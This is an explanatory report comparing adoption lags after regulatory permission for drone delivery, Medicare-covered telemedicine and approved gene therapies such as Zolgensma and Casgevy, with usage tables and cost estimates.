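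Zipline delivers for Walmart and for restaurants. According to Food On Demand, its first site in Dallas took ten weeks to reach 100 deliveries a day, and newer sites reached that rate sooner. Its worldwide delivery total also includes medical supplies, which it plans to fly for an American hospital group (Popa, 2026, *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic*). Wing and Walmart plan to have more than 270 sites within reach of 40 million Americans by 2027 (sUAS News, 2026, *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service*). Walmart plans another 300 with Zipline (Ohlemeier, 2026, *Walmart Expands Nation’s Largest Retail Drone Delivery Operation*).

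| Date | Company | Deliveries to date, at least | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Walmart | 10,000 | Walmart |
| April 2024 | Zipline, worldwide | 1 million | Food On Demand |
| June 2025 | Walmart | 150,000 | Walmart |
| October 2025 | Walmart | 300,000 | Fortune |
| January 2026 | Zipline, worldwide | 2 million | Food On Demand |
| May 2026 | Walmart | 1 million | Walmart |
| June 2026 | Wing | 1 million | sUAS News |
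| July 2026 | Zipline, worldwide | 2.5 million | Popa |
| November 2026 | Walmart | 2 million | Ohlemeier |

The totals overlap because Wing and Zipline both count deliveries they made for Walmart. Amazon is far behind. It told CNBC in May 2023 that its drones had made 100 deliveries, and eMarketer's *Walmart and Wing aim to reach 40 million US consumers via drone* found its service still limited to parts of Texas and Arizona in 2026.

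American carriers handled about 22 billion parcels in 2024, or 60 million a day, according to the shipping company Pitney Bowes. Walmart's drone deliveries averaged about 6,000 a day between late May and early November 2026. Including restaurant orders and other operators, drones probably made between 10,000 and 20,000 deliveries a day nationally, or at most one for every 3,000 parcels. This was more than seven and a half years after Wing received its first certificate.

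Meal delivery may be a better comparison than parcels for a service that mostly brings groceries and hot food. DoorDash, the largest American meal-delivery company, handled about 7 million orders a day in 2024, some of them abroad. 20,000 drone deliveries a day are still only 0.3% of that smaller number.

Local figures are higher, as they were for robotaxis. Zipline made more than a million deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth in the first ten months of 2026, according to *Zipline nearly triples its value to $21.5bn as Walmart adds 300 sites* (Dina, 2026). That is about 3,200 a day, or 0.2% of the perhaps 1.5 million parcels the area receives daily.

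Growth has been fast, but cumulative totals make its pace hard to judge. When Walmart announced that 40% of its first million deliveries had come in a single quarter, DroneXL concluded that the curve had "gone vertical". Deliveries averaged about 4,500 a day that quarter, then rose roughly 40% in five months, to about 6,000 a day. From summer 2025 to summer 2026, the daily rate grew about fivefold.

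One per cent of parcels would be 600,000 deliveries a day. If drone deliveries kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach that number in 2029. At the slower pace of mid-2026, a little more than doubling each year, they would reach it in 2031 or 2032. To make that many, the roughly 590 Walmart sites that Wing and Zipline have or plan would each need to average about 1,000 deliveries a day, up from fewer than 100 in 2026. Uber wants a million drone deliveries a day with Zipline by 2029, so at least one large company is planning for growth close to the faster rate.

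### Rwanda: one buyer and one regulator

Zipline turned to delivery in 2014, when the flights it wanted to make were illegal in the United States. Many investors therefore refused to fund it. It went to Rwanda instead, and in 2016 began flying blood to hospitals there under a government contract.

Because Zipline had one buyer, a single contract covered 21 hospitals, and the company did not have to win customers one by one or wait for them to form a habit. The cargo also justified a high price. According to Sequoia Capital, Zipline's cost per delivery has since fallen from $300 to $12. A health ministry might pay $300 to get blood to a patient who is bleeding to death, but few shoppers would pay that much to have groceries delivered.

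Rwanda's aviation regulator was part of the same government that wanted the blood delivered. The country made an exemption to its existing aviation rules, and the regulator accepted considerable risk early on. Zipline's chief executive says the drones "very often" came down by emergency parachute in the first few years. The FAA has less reason to accept such risk, because it would take much of the blame for a crash while retailers and their customers got most of the benefit.

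Even with permission and a willing buyer, Zipline served only one of the 21 hospitals for its first nine months. Its chief executive estimated that the aircraft was about 15% of the problem. The company also had to build systems for stock, maintenance, ordering and air traffic control. Use then rose quickly. By 2019 Zipline said it was carrying about 65% of the blood delivered outside the capital, which puts the adoption lag to 10% of that small market at under three years.

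Only part of Zipline's experience abroad carried over to the United States. The company could bring safety data from years of flying, but it had no single American buyer that could sign a contract covering the whole country. It began serious talks with the FAA around 2020, got its certificate in 2022 and launched its present home-delivery service in January 2025.

### What a general rule would leave unsolved

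Industry officials regard the new rule as a starting point for commercial scale, according to Aviation Week's *Waypoint*. AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, is more optimistic, predicting in a statement published by the U.S. Department of Transportation that a national framework "will enable safe, scalable commercial drone operations". Part 108 would probably matter most to companies that have no airline certificate. The old system had already loosened enough to allow Wing and Zipline's growth in 2026. Zipline raised $1.5 billion that November while the rule was still unpublished, though its investors may have expected it soon.

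Traffic management is one of the remaining obstacles. Delivery drones fly below the altitudes that controllers normally handle, so operators exchange flight plans through shared software and adjust routes to avoid conflicts. The FAA was still testing such systems in 2023. By mid-November 2026 these systems had handled a total of 2.2 million flights, little more than two days' traffic at Uber's target. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft will communicate and avoid collisions. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the FAA is recruiting eight state, local or tribal governments for a new pilot programme on flights at airports and in controlled airspace.

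Cost also remains a problem. Zipline's service costs $12 a delivery, which is expensive for the small orders it suits. DroneXL puts those orders at under $30. Weight limits keep them small, since Wing's drone carries less than three pounds and Zipline's newer model up to eight. Zipline expects its service to become cheaper than sending a car, but it is not yet.

Noise is another problem. Zipline's chief executive concedes that most drones sound grating, and his company keeps its aircraft about 100 metres up and lowers the package in a quiet pod. The FAA warns operators that noise can disturb people even when it falls below the legal threshold for a significant impact, so a favourable environmental review may not satisfy the neighbours. In 2024, after residents complained about the sound, the mayor of College Station, Texas, wrote to the agency to oppose Amazon's plan to raise its flights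 there from 200 to 469 a day.

Operators choose where to base their drones, but each hub must also comply with local zoning and land-use rules, and some need a city's approval. So a company with federal permission to fly across a region may still have to negotiate with individual towns for its launch sites.

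## Telemedicine: decades of narrow permission, then sudden use in 2020

Telemedicine, or medical visits by video or telephone, mostly uses equipment that doctors and patients already own, whereas drone companies have to build aircraft and launch sites before they can serve anyone. American law never banned telemedicine outright, and a doctor licensed in the patient's state could often offer it to anyone willing to pay. The main restriction was on insurance coverage. Medicare, the US public insurer, paid for very few such visits until March 2020, when it began paying for a great many because of the pandemic.

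### What Medicare paid for

The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 required Medicare to begin paying for remote consultations by January 1999, but only for patients in rural areas with a shortage of health professionals. A law passed in 2000 extended payment, from October 2001, to ordinary office visits and psychotherapy, and to every county outside a metropolitan area. This expansion cost much less than the Congressional Budget Office had predicted.

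The rural condition then stayed in place for most kinds of care for almost two decades. *Mandated report* (2023), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes the old rules and the temporary waivers that replaced them in the first weeks of the pandemic. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the government also relaxed licensing limits.

| Condition | Before March 2020 | Under the waivers |
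|---|---|---|
| Patient's location | A clinic, hospital or other approved site in a rural area | Anywhere, including at home |
| Services | About 100 | About 240 |
| Technology | Live video | Video, or telephone alone for more than 80 services |
| Clinician's fee | The lower rate for work inside a hospital | The same as for a visit in person |
| Patient's share of the cost | Standard | Clinicians could reduce or waive it |
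| Medical licence | Held in the patient's state | Medicare dropped its own requirement, but state law still applied |

The rule on location removed most of the convenience. Rural patients had to travel to a clinic to see a doctor on a screen, and city patients usually couldn't use the benefit, with exceptions for conditions such as stroke and kidney failure. The lower fee also gave doctors a reason to avoid telemedicine. At 2023 rates, they would have received $66 for a mid-length office visit by telemedicine instead of $91 in person, or 27% less.

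### Use before the pandemic

Mafi, Vangala and colleagues (2026), in *Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023*, analysed 120 million visits by 3.04 million insured adults. In 2019 telemedicine made up about 0.25% of visits, both in the regions that later used it most and in those that used it least. More than half of the patients in these regions had commercial insurance, which Medicare's rules don't govern, so Medicare law can't have been the only obstacle. The low share of visits doesn't prove that demand was low, because many private insurers had limits of their own.

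Use was also low where Medicare did pay. *Trends in Outpatient Telemedicine Utilization Among Rural Medicare Beneficiaries, 2010 to 2019* covers rural patients in traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly. These patients had 257,979 remote visits in 2019, six times as many as in 2010, but only 0.9% of the patients had any.

For two decades, Medicare largely restricted telemedicine payment to rural patients. Once payment no longer depended on location, MedPAC found that city patients used telemedicine more than rural ones. Poorer internet connections in rural areas may explain the difference.

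### The surge and the level since

In February 2020, telemedicine accounted for less than 1% of primary care visits in traditional Medicare. By April it accounted for 43.5%, according to Open Minds' *Nearly Half Of Medicare Primary Care Visits Were Provided Using Telehealth*. By May, as patients began returning to clinics, the share had fallen to about 30%. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, reported 52.7 million remote visits for 2020, up from 840,000 in 2019 (CMS (2021)).

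The adoption lag therefore depends almost entirely on which permission it is measured from. Telemedicine reached 1% of visits about 21 years after Medicare's first payments in January 1999, and it passed 10% in the same few weeks. Measured from the waivers of March 2020, both lags were about a month or less. No company had to build anything first, and millions of patients suddenly had a strong reason to stay at home.

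Telemedicine made up more than 40% of Medicare outpatient visits in the first months of the pandemic but has since settled at about 5%, according to *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown* (Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). It passed the 10% threshold for scaled deployment, then fell back below it.

The figures in CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) look much higher because they count patients instead of visits. The denominator is everyone in traditional Medicare who received a service that could have been provided by telemedicine, between 27 and 31 million people a year.

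| Year | Patients with at least one remote visit |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 48% |
| 2021 | 34% |
| 2022 | 29% |
| 2023 | 25% |
| 2024 | 25% |
| 2025 | 23% |

This table counts every patient who had at least one remote visit in the year, even if it was by telephone. Mehrotra and colleagues counted 11.1 million remote visits by 4.3 million patients in the first half of 2025, an average of about 2.6 each.

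Telemedicine use ended up at a similar level among patients with other insurers. *National Trends in Telehealth Utilization, 2020–2023*, which uses a national survey covering all kinds of insurance, reports that telemedicine made up 4.8% of visits in 2023. Among privately insured patients, it accounted for 5.0% of the items on medical claims in late 2025 and 5.5% in early 2026, according to AAPP's *Mental Health Continues To Drive Most Telehealth Claims*. Slow growth may have resumed, though a single winter quarter is weak evidence.

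### Mental health and everything else

The 5% average combines mental health with other care, and the difference between them is very large. *Telehealth vs In-Person Outpatient Mental Health Service Use and Spending* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) covers 9.5 million traditional Medicare patients with mental health visits, across five diagnosis groups, including depression and anxiety. *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase* (Lee, Chun and colleagues, 2025) sorts specialties into three groups by their use of telemedicine. *Telehealth Use for Primary Care Visits Has Stabilized* (Bartelt, Higgs and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for primary care alone from a large database of health records.

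| Kind of care | Period | Remote share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | January 2019 to February 2020 | 2.1% | Medicare claims for the five groups of diagnoses | McBain and colleagues |
| Mental health | March to December 2020 | 54.4% | The same | McBain and colleagues |
| Mental health | 2021 to 2023 | 42.9% | The same | McBain and colleagues |
| Psychiatry and psychology | January 2021 to June 2024 | 43.8% | Office visits by Medicare patients aged 65 and over | Lee and colleagues |
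| Primary care and many other specialties | January 2021 to June 2024 | 9.1% | The same | Lee and colleagues |
| Eye, ear, foot, bone and plastic surgery specialties | January 2021 to June 2024 | 5.3% | The same | Lee and colleagues |
| Primary care | Since mid-2023 | 6–7% | Encounters in the records database | Bartelt and colleagues |

Even within mental health, telehealth's share depends on which visits are counted. The American Hospital Association's *HHS reports 52.7 million Medicare telehealth visits during pandemic* (2021) puts telehealth at a third of 2020 visits to behavioural health specialists, well below McBain and colleagues' 54.4%. The lower figure includes January and February, before the surge, and leaves out mental health care by family doctors.

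Mental health care is better suited to video than orthopaedics is, because a psychiatrist mostly needs to talk with the patient, while an orthopaedic surgeon often needs to examine a joint. But before 2020, mental health care was provided by video almost as rarely as other care, so suitability alone had not been enough to make video visits common.

### Permission, payment and the pandemic

In March 2020 Medicare began paying for telemedicine visits with patients at home and raised the fee for them, just as going to a clinic became dangerous. Claims from that year can't show how much each change contributed to the rise in telemedicine. ASPE (2023), the US health department's research office, attributes the rise to both the waivers and people's precautions. MedPAC considered it impossible to separate telemedicine's effects from the pandemic's in data that ended in 2021.

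In later years, Medicare kept most of the waivers while fear of infection faded, and telemedicine fell from more than 40% of visits to about 5%, so most of the peak depended on the emergency as well as the permission. The remaining 5% is about 20 times the 2019 level. The waivers and the higher fee probably explain much of that increase, but the pandemic also made doctors buy equipment and patients try telemedicine, and a change in the law alone might have taken years to do that.

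Regional differences also show that federal permission was not enough by itself. Mafi and colleagues ranked the country's 306 hospital regions by telemedicine use in 2020. Telemedicine made up 40.7% of visits in the top fifth and 2.5% in the bottom fifth, although the same Medicare waivers applied in both. More than half of the patients in the top fifth lived in the Northeast, which the virus hit early, and over 94% lived in urban areas, compared with 47% in the bottom fifth.

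The best test without a pandemic came on 1 October 2025, when the waivers lapsed during a government shutdown. Doctors could still treat patients by video but didn't know whether Medicare would pay them. Mehrotra and colleagues compared the first 17 days of October with the previous three months. Telemedicine's share of visits fell by 24% in traditional Medicare and by 13% in Medicare Advantage, where coverage comes from private plans that could keep paying for visits at home. If the drop in the private plans reflects other changes that autumn, the lapse accounts for about 11 percentage points. If the lapse made doctors wary of remote visits for all their Medicare patients, the full 24% is the better estimate.

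A permanent loss of coverage would probably reduce remote visits more than the lapse did. The lapse didn't apply to mental health, according to the Medicare bulletin quoted in AAPP's *Telehealth During the Federal Shutdown*. Mental and neurodevelopmental conditions accounted for about a third of Medicare's telemedicine spending in 2021. If visits for these conditions made up a third of remote visits in 2025 and didn't fall at all, other remote visits must have fallen by 36%. Many doctors may also have continued remote visits in the hope that Medicare would pay for them later, which it eventually agreed to do.

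The effect of the higher fee is harder to separate from the effect of permission to treat patients at home, because Medicare introduced both together. MedPAC wanted Medicare to return to the lower fee after the emergency while still covering visits at home for a time. That would have been a useful test of the fee's effect, but Medicare kept the higher fee when the emergency ended in May 2023.

Australia came closer to changing only the payment rules. In July 2022 it stopped paying general practitioners for standard long consultations by telephone but kept paying for those by video. *Uptake of video telehealth in general practice* found only a small immediate rise in video use. Over the whole year, the share of patients seen remotely who used video still fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. Payment rules may affect whether doctors offer remote visits more than they affect the choice between telephone and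 video.

Licensing seems to have mattered less for Medicare patients. MedPAC found that few remote services crossed state lines in 2020 and 2021, and 95% of remote office visits were with established patients. It may have mattered more to companies that wanted to treat patients nationwide from one place.

### Total visits and spending

Medicare had long hesitated to cover telemedicine because easy access might lead to many extra visits. Mafi and colleagues tested this by comparing regions in the top and bottom fifths of telemedicine use before (2019) and after (2021 to 2023) the expansion. Total visits in the high-use regions were 2.4% lower than expected (95% confidence interval from 8.1% lower to 3.6% higher), and spending was 0.5% lower (from 13.1% lower to 13.9% higher).

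The result is fairly good evidence against a large rise in visits but weak evidence about spending, since the interval for spending includes a 10% increase. The visit count also excludes mental health, where the two groups of regions were already diverging before the pandemic.

Lee and colleagues did include mental health. They compared specialties instead of regions, using 539 million visits by 60.5 million traditional Medicare patients from January 2019 to June 2024. Relative to the specialties that used telemedicine least, total visits fell 4% further in specialties with intermediate use and 9% further in mental health. A shortage of therapists could also have caused the drop in mental health visits, so the drop doesn't show that telemedicine reduces visits. But if video had created many extra appointments, they should have appeared in mental health.

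McBain and colleagues found that monthly mental health claims rose 4%, from 9,033 per 100,000 patients before the pandemic to 9,395 in 2021–2023. Modelled monthly spending rose about 23%, from $71,109 to $87,792 per 10,000 patients, although the paper's discussion section puts the increase at 11%. The study had no comparison group, so other changes in prices or care could account for the increase.

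Some earlier evidence, however, links telemedicine to more visits and higher costs. MedPAC found that between late 2019 and late 2021, total visits fell less and costs rose slightly more in areas with heavy telemedicine use, though the pandemic was still distorting both. *Telehealth Adoption and Discontinuation by US Hospitals* found that hospitals that introduced video consultations between 2016 and 2018 had more visits and higher expenses than similar hospitals. These hospitals, which invested before the waivers, may have been trying to attract new patients, whereas most doctors in 2020 were trying to keep seeing their existing ones.

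Comparisons of individual visits make telemedicine look cheaper. The University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Telehealth didn’t increase total Medicare visits, but did drive down post-visit costs* reports that Medicare paid $82 less over the 30 days after a remote visit than after an in-person one. In another study, which HealthDay (2026) summarised, average charges over 30 days were $97 after a remote visit and $509 after one in person. But patients and doctors choose video partly because a problem looks simple to treat that way, and statistical matching can only partly correct for this.

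The newer studies suggest that telemedicine mostly replaces in-person visits. It saves the patient a journey but still takes the doctor's time. Lee and colleagues suggest that doctors' fixed schedules kept total visits from rising. Telemedicine can't expand care much without more doctors or shorter appointments, unlike software that can serve another user at almost no cost.

### Did the law hold telemedicine back?

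The strongest evidence for the view that it did comes from mental health care. Remote care rose from 2% of claims to more than half within months and stayed above 40% after vaccines arrived. Therapists' patients could have used video years earlier, since the technology had not suddenly improved. In other kinds of care, the lasting rise was smaller but still large compared with almost no use in 2019.

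The opposing view is that patients and doctors wanted little telemedicine outside mental health. In survey results for 2021 to 2023 reported by HealthDay, telemedicine accounted for more than 45% of mental health visits but only 3.3% of other visits, although the waivers covered both. In MedPAC's survey, only 40% of Medicare patients who had used telemedicine said they were interested in continuing after the pandemic. Even people who find travel difficult used it less as the emergency passed. *Telehealth among Medicare Advantage beneficiaries with and without Alzheimer's Disease* found this decline among people with dementia, for whom technology and the need to involve a carer can be obstacles.

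Both views fit part of the record. Limits on coverage probably held back telemedicine for mental health care and for a small share of other visits that suited video. Once Medicare removed those limits, the need for physical examination and people's preference for seeing a doctor in person seem to have become the main constraints on telemedicine for other care. A forecaster in April 2020 who expected telemedicine to keep its 43.5% share of primary care visits would have been too high by a factor of about six, while one who had projected the slow growth of the 2010s would have missed almost all of the change in mental health care.

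### Permission with an end date

Congress made home coverage permanent for mental health care in December 2020, but required occasional in-person visits, a requirement it later postponed. For most other care, it has only extended the waivers, to the end of 2024, then to March 2025, September 2025 and January 2026. The waivers lapsed after the last two dates. On 3 February 2026 Congress extended them to 31 December 2027, according to the American College of Physicians' *Expiration of Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities*. ASHA (2026), the speech therapists' association, points out that the new date doesn't coincide with a government funding deadline, which makes another accidental lapse less likely.

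Short extensions make it harder to justify an investment that takes years to pay off. Suppose a clinic spends $60,000 on software, training and a new appointment system, and earns an extra $2,500 a month as a result. It needs 24 months to recover the money. The latest extension gave it just under 23 months, and the three before it gave it less than seven months each.

Mehrotra and colleagues argue that providers have had to plan staff and technology around the possibility that coverage would end, but they don't measure how much investment this prevented. The law firm Greenbaum, Rowe, Smith & Davis advises clinics to review their telemedicine systems and contracts because of the 2027 deadline. This shows that the deadline affects planning, but not that it has stopped any purchase. Kyles (2026), in *Telehealth claims continue to fall, as eligibility wavers*, suggests that the shutdown and uncertainty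 may explain why the share of patients using telemedicine fell from 25% to 23% in 2025. Use had held steady through 2023 and 2024 despite an approaching end date, perhaps because clinics had already paid for their equipment during the pandemic. Temporary permission may therefore discourage new services more than it reduces existing ones.

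## Gene therapies: approved products and the patients treated

After approval, gene therapies reach patients much more slowly than telemedicine did after Medicare changed its payment rules. Before a hospital can treat anyone, it may have to train staff, agree on terms with the manufacturer and find a transplant bed. Some approved products have reached almost no patients.

A gene therapy treats disease by adding or changing genetic material in a patient's cells. In the simpler of the two main kinds, doctors inject a modified virus that carries a working gene. In the other, a laboratory alters some of the patient's own cells and doctors return them. Patients usually receive a gene therapy only once, because the change should last for years and antibodies to the virus generally rule out a second injection. They are treated in specialist centres, which can deal with risks such as liver damage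 or weeks without working bone marrow. US list prices run from $850,000 to more than $4 million, because most of the diseases are rare and companies charge all at once for many years of expected benefit.

### From the first trial to the first products

In September 1990 doctors at the US National Institutes of Health began the first authorised trial of gene therapy as a treatment. They took white blood cells from a four-year-old girl with a severe immune deficiency, added the gene she lacked, and returned the cells to her. She kept taking her existing medicine, so the trial could not show how much the gene helped.

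Regulators kept allowing trials, but the technology was not yet safe. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in a Philadelphia trial, died after a reaction to the virus used to deliver the gene. A few years later, five of the 20 children in French and British trials for another immune deficiency developed leukaemia, because the treatment had inserted the new gene near genes that can cause cancer.

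China approved the first commercial gene therapy, Gendicine, in October 2003. Doctors inject it into tumours of the head and neck, and its developers later reported that more than 30,000 patients had received it over 12 years. Regulators in Europe and the United States never approved it. In 2012, Europe approved its first product, Glybera, 22 years after the first gene therapy trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed in August 2017 with Kymriah, a cancer treatment made from altered immune cells, and in December with Luxturna, its first gene therapy for an inherited disease.

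Gene therapy as a field first received legal permission with the 1990 trial. For individual products, the lags below start at the first marketing approval, because a trial admits only a few volunteers.

| Product | Disease | First approval | Patients treated commercially | Withdrawn from a market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glybera | Lipoprotein lipase deficiency, which stops the body clearing fat from the blood | EU, October 2012 | 1 | Europe, 2017 |
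| Luxturna | A form of inherited blindness | US, December 2017 | At least 103, in one international registry | No |
| Zolgensma | Spinal muscular atrophy | US, May 2019 | More than 5,000, including trials and free doses | No |
| Zynteglo | Beta thalassaemia | EU, mid-2019 | Dozens | Europe, 2022 |
| Roctavian | Haemophilia A | EU, August 2022 | 10 to 20 by the end of 2024 | Limited to the US, Germany and Italy in 2024; offered for sale in 2025 |
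| Hemgenix | Haemophilia B | US, November 2022 | Dozens | No |
| Casgevy | Sickle cell disease and beta thalassaemia | UK, November 2023 | About 200 by autumn 2026 | No |

The Zolgensma total comes from Fierce Pharma's *Novartis scores FDA approval for new version of SMA gene therapy*. The figures for Zynteglo and Hemgenix are rough estimates. The Roctavian figure is based on the product's revenue, which was about $30 million for 2023 and 2024 combined.

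The number of Casgevy patients also has to be estimated. Vertex sells the treatment and shares the profits with its co-developer, CRISPR Therapeutics. CRISPR Therapeutics (2025) counted 39 patients infused by the end of September 2025, and Vertex (2026) reported another 30 in the last quarter of 2025, for a total of 69. Casgevy then earned $218 million in the first nine months of 2026. At the 2025 average of $1.8 million per infusion, that is about 120 more patients, or roughly 190 in all. *Vertex Pharmaceuticals Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wilder, 2026) gives about 200 infusions for the third quarter alone. This is almost certainly the total since launch, because the quarter's revenue of $99 million would cover only about 55 infusions.

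Quarterly growth rates are easy to misread when the numbers are this small. The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics posts $99m CASGEVY quarter as pipeline advances* (2026) describes a nearly sixfold rise in revenue over a year, but only ten people received the treatment in the earlier quarter. Revenue had not quite doubled since the last quarter of 2025.

### Few eligible patients, or few of them treated

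A low patient count can reflect a rare disease, low uptake among eligible patients, or both. Both applied to Glybera, a gene therapy for lipoprotein lipase deficiency. The disease affects one or two people in a million, so even full uptake would have meant hundreds of patients in Europe. Only one patient received Glybera commercially, in Berlin in 2015.

Zolgensma also had a small eligible population but reached it quickly. It treats spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. About 300 American babies a year are born with SMA, so at most about 600 were eligible when the FDA approved Zolgensma for children under two in May 2019. Sales reached $361 million by the end of the year, mostly in the United States. At the list price of $2.1 million, that is about 170 patients, or more than a quarter of those eligible. Its adoption lag to 10% of eligible American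 infants was therefore under eight months.

Casgevy has a far larger market and much lower uptake. Vertex estimated that more than 60,000 people aged 12 and over were eligible in the countries that had approved it by early 2026. Nearly three years after the first approval, patients had received about 200 infusions, equal to 0.3% of that population. If infusions stayed at 55 a quarter, the total would reach 1% in the second half of 2028. If they kept growing by 30% a quarter, as revenue did in the summer of 2026, it would reach 1% about a year sooner.

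The 60,000 figure is a company's estimate of how many people are medically eligible, and many of them may not want a treatment that begins with chemotherapy. If only one in five were willing to have it, Casgevy would already have reached 1.7% of that group.

On 1 July 2026 the FDA extended its approval of Casgevy to children aged two and over (FDA, 2026). CRISPR Therapeutics (2026) reported that the decision came 53 days after filing and made about 5,500 more patients potentially eligible. With uptake below 1%, wider eligibility does little to raise total use in the near term.

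### One Casgevy patient, from referral to infusion

Suppose a 25-year-old woman with severe sickle cell disease asks for a referral in January. Her red blood cells stiffen and block small vessels, which causes attacks of severe pain. Casgevy would edit her blood stem cells so that they make a form of haemoglobin that normally fades after birth and does not stiffen the cells.

1. **Referral and assessment, January to March.** She needs a centre that Vertex has authorised. In Europe, EMA rules also require a doctor with experience of stem cell transplants. The centre tests her heart, lungs and liver, and her insurer reviews the request. The chemotherapy can make her infertile, so she may first want to freeze eggs. She also has regular transfusions for at least eight weeks before the next step.
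2. **Cell collection, April and May.** A drug moves stem cells from her bone marrow into her blood, and a machine filters them out over up to three days. The US label, published by the FDA, sets a minimum dose of 3 million stem cells per kilogram, or 180 million if she weighs 60 kilograms. The centre also stores unedited cells as a backup. Sickle cell patients in the main trial typically needed two rounds of collection, at least two weeks apart, and some needed six.
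3. **Manufacture, May to November.** A factory edits the cells and tests them, which can take up to six months. If the batch fails, she has to give more cells.
4. **Chemotherapy and infusion, November.** Four days of a drug called busulfan destroy her remaining bone marrow to make room for the edited cells. The infusion itself is short.
5. **Recovery, November and December.** She stays in hospital for four to six weeks until the new cells produce enough white blood cells to protect her from infection.

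This patient waits about seven months between her first collection and her infusion. Actual waits seem to have been longer. Forty patients had given cells by early November 2024, according to Fierce Pharma's *Vertex's Casgevy breaks ground with 1st commercial patient infusions*, but the number infused did not reach 39 until the end of September 2025, almost 11 months later. About 165 patients had had their first collection by that September, and the revenue-based estimate has infusions passing 165 in August 2026, again about 11 months later. If some patients drop out after collection, the true wait is somewhat shorter, because the infusion count then includes patients who had their first collection later.

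In 2025, according to the Thalassaemia International Federation, 301 people started the process, 147 had a first collection and 64 received an infusion. The gap between starts and infusions is partly due to the time between the two. Most of the 64 had probably started in 2024, so dividing 64 by 301 would give a misleading success rate. By November 2026 more than 750 people had started since launch, so infusions are likely to keep increasing even if referrals level off.

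Hospital capacity could become the next limit. Vertex had 45 treatment centres in late 2024 and was aiming for 75. If each of the 75 reserved one bed year-round for Casgevy, and patients stayed four to six weeks, they could treat 650 to 975 patients a year. That is three or four times the pace of late 2026, but treating 60,000 people would still take more than 60 years. In practice, those beds also serve leukaemia patients, who can't safely wait.

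The rival treatment Lyfgenia follows almost the same steps. BioSpace's *Sickle Cell Gene Therapies Casgevy and Lyfgenia Still Lacking Traction* (2026) reports that Lyfgenia had reached more than 100 patients, more than Casgevy had by the end of 2025, although regulators have approved it only for sickle cell disease. Its maker's existing network of centres that gave Zynteglo may have helped.

Vertex is working on gentler ways to prepare the bone marrow, which would help more than faster manufacturing if fear of chemotherapy keeps most eligible people away. The company's figures can't show whether this is so, since they cover only people who have started treatment.

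### Why Zolgensma spread faster

Zolgensma comes in frozen vials that a hospital can order once a baby's diagnosis and blood tests are complete. Doctors give it through a drip over about an hour. It requires no cell collection, separate manufacturing for each patient or chemotherapy, although the baby needs steroids and months of liver checks. Zolgensma reached about 170 patients in the first seven months after its approval. BioSpace's *Patients At Last Begin Receiving Vertex-CRISPR and Bluebird Sickle Cell Gene Therapies* reported that Casgevy had reached none by 1 August 2024, more than eight months after the UK approved it.

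Ease of delivery can't be the whole explanation. Roctavian and Hemgenix are also single infusions that need no cells from the patient, but their use has grown very slowly. Pfizer's Beqvez, another one-off treatment for haemophilia B, won US approval in April 2024, and Pfizer dropped it ten months later with no commercial patients treated.

Regular injections already prevent most bleeding in haemophilia, so patients can wait for a better gene therapy. Those who take one now will probably have antibodies that bar them from a better one later, and Roctavian's effect fades over several years in many patients. Babies with the severest form of SMA can't wait, because without treatment most die or need permanent ventilation before the age of two. In Zolgensma's first trial, all 15 babies were alive and free of permanent ventilation at 20 months, compared with 8% in an earlier untreated group.

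A competing drug, Spinraza, had been available since late 2016, but children needed spinal injections of it every few months for life. Spinraza cost $750,000 in the first year and $375,000 each year after that, or $2.25 million over five years. If Zolgensma's effect lasted, an insurer could therefore see it as the cheaper choice.

Newborn screening mattered more for keeping use high than for the fast start. Only a minority of American states screened babies for SMA in 2019, so most of the early patients already had symptoms. By early 2024 every state screened for it. Screening finds babies while most of their nerve cells are still alive, and it brings nearly every new case to a specialist within weeks. Screening alone is not enough to keep use high. American hospitals have tested newborns for sickle cell disease for decades, but those babies had no approved gene therapy until 2026, and they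 are seldom in immediate danger.

Zolgensma's annual sales peaked at almost $1.4 billion in 2022 and were $1.2 billion in 2024. Kadam (2026), in *Novartis broadens Zolgensma’s reach as FDA nod revives SMA growth story*, writes that the therapy struggled to sustain its early momentum. The most likely reason is that doctors had treated the backlog of eligible young children and were left mainly with newborns. Of the roughly 9,000 Americans with SMA, about 600, or less than 7%, were under two, so the age limit left few patients eligible at any one time.

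The FDA lifted that limit in November 2025 by approving Itvisma, a version for patients aged two and over. Doctors inject it into the fluid around the spinal cord. It uses less virus, and the dose doesn't rise with body weight. Older patients are less likely to need treatment within weeks, and many already take other drugs, so Zolgensma's first year is a poor guide to how fast Itvisma will spread.

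### Payment by results

These products are often approved before their price is settled. The European Commission approved Itvisma in July 2026, but SMA Europe (2026), a patients' federation, notes that each country must still decide on pricing and payment. Germany settled both for Casgevy in May 2026, 27 months after EU approval. England moved faster when it extended Casgevy to children aged 5 to 11. Pinching (2026), in *Vertex wins MHRA backing for wider Casgevy use*, reported the UK authorisation and a payment agreement with the National Health Service together.

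Insurers worry about paying millions for an effect that may not last, so several makers have offered refunds. In the United States, Zynteglo's maker refunds up to 80% of the $2.8 million price if the patient still needs transfusions within two years. If the treatment fails in one patient in ten and each failure earns the full 80%, the average refund is 10% × 80% × $2.8 million, or $224,000, and the insurer still pays almost $2.6 million per patient. The refund protects an insurer against a bad result but barely lowers the expected cost of a treatment that usually works.

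Instalments spread the cost and can stop if the treatment fails. In Europe, Zynteglo's maker offered to accept its €1.6 million price over five years, with the last four payments dependent on results. Talks with German authorities still broke down over the total price, and the company left Europe. Long contracts are also difficult for American insurers because patients often change insurer, so the one that pays for a treatment this year may receive none of the savings ten years later.

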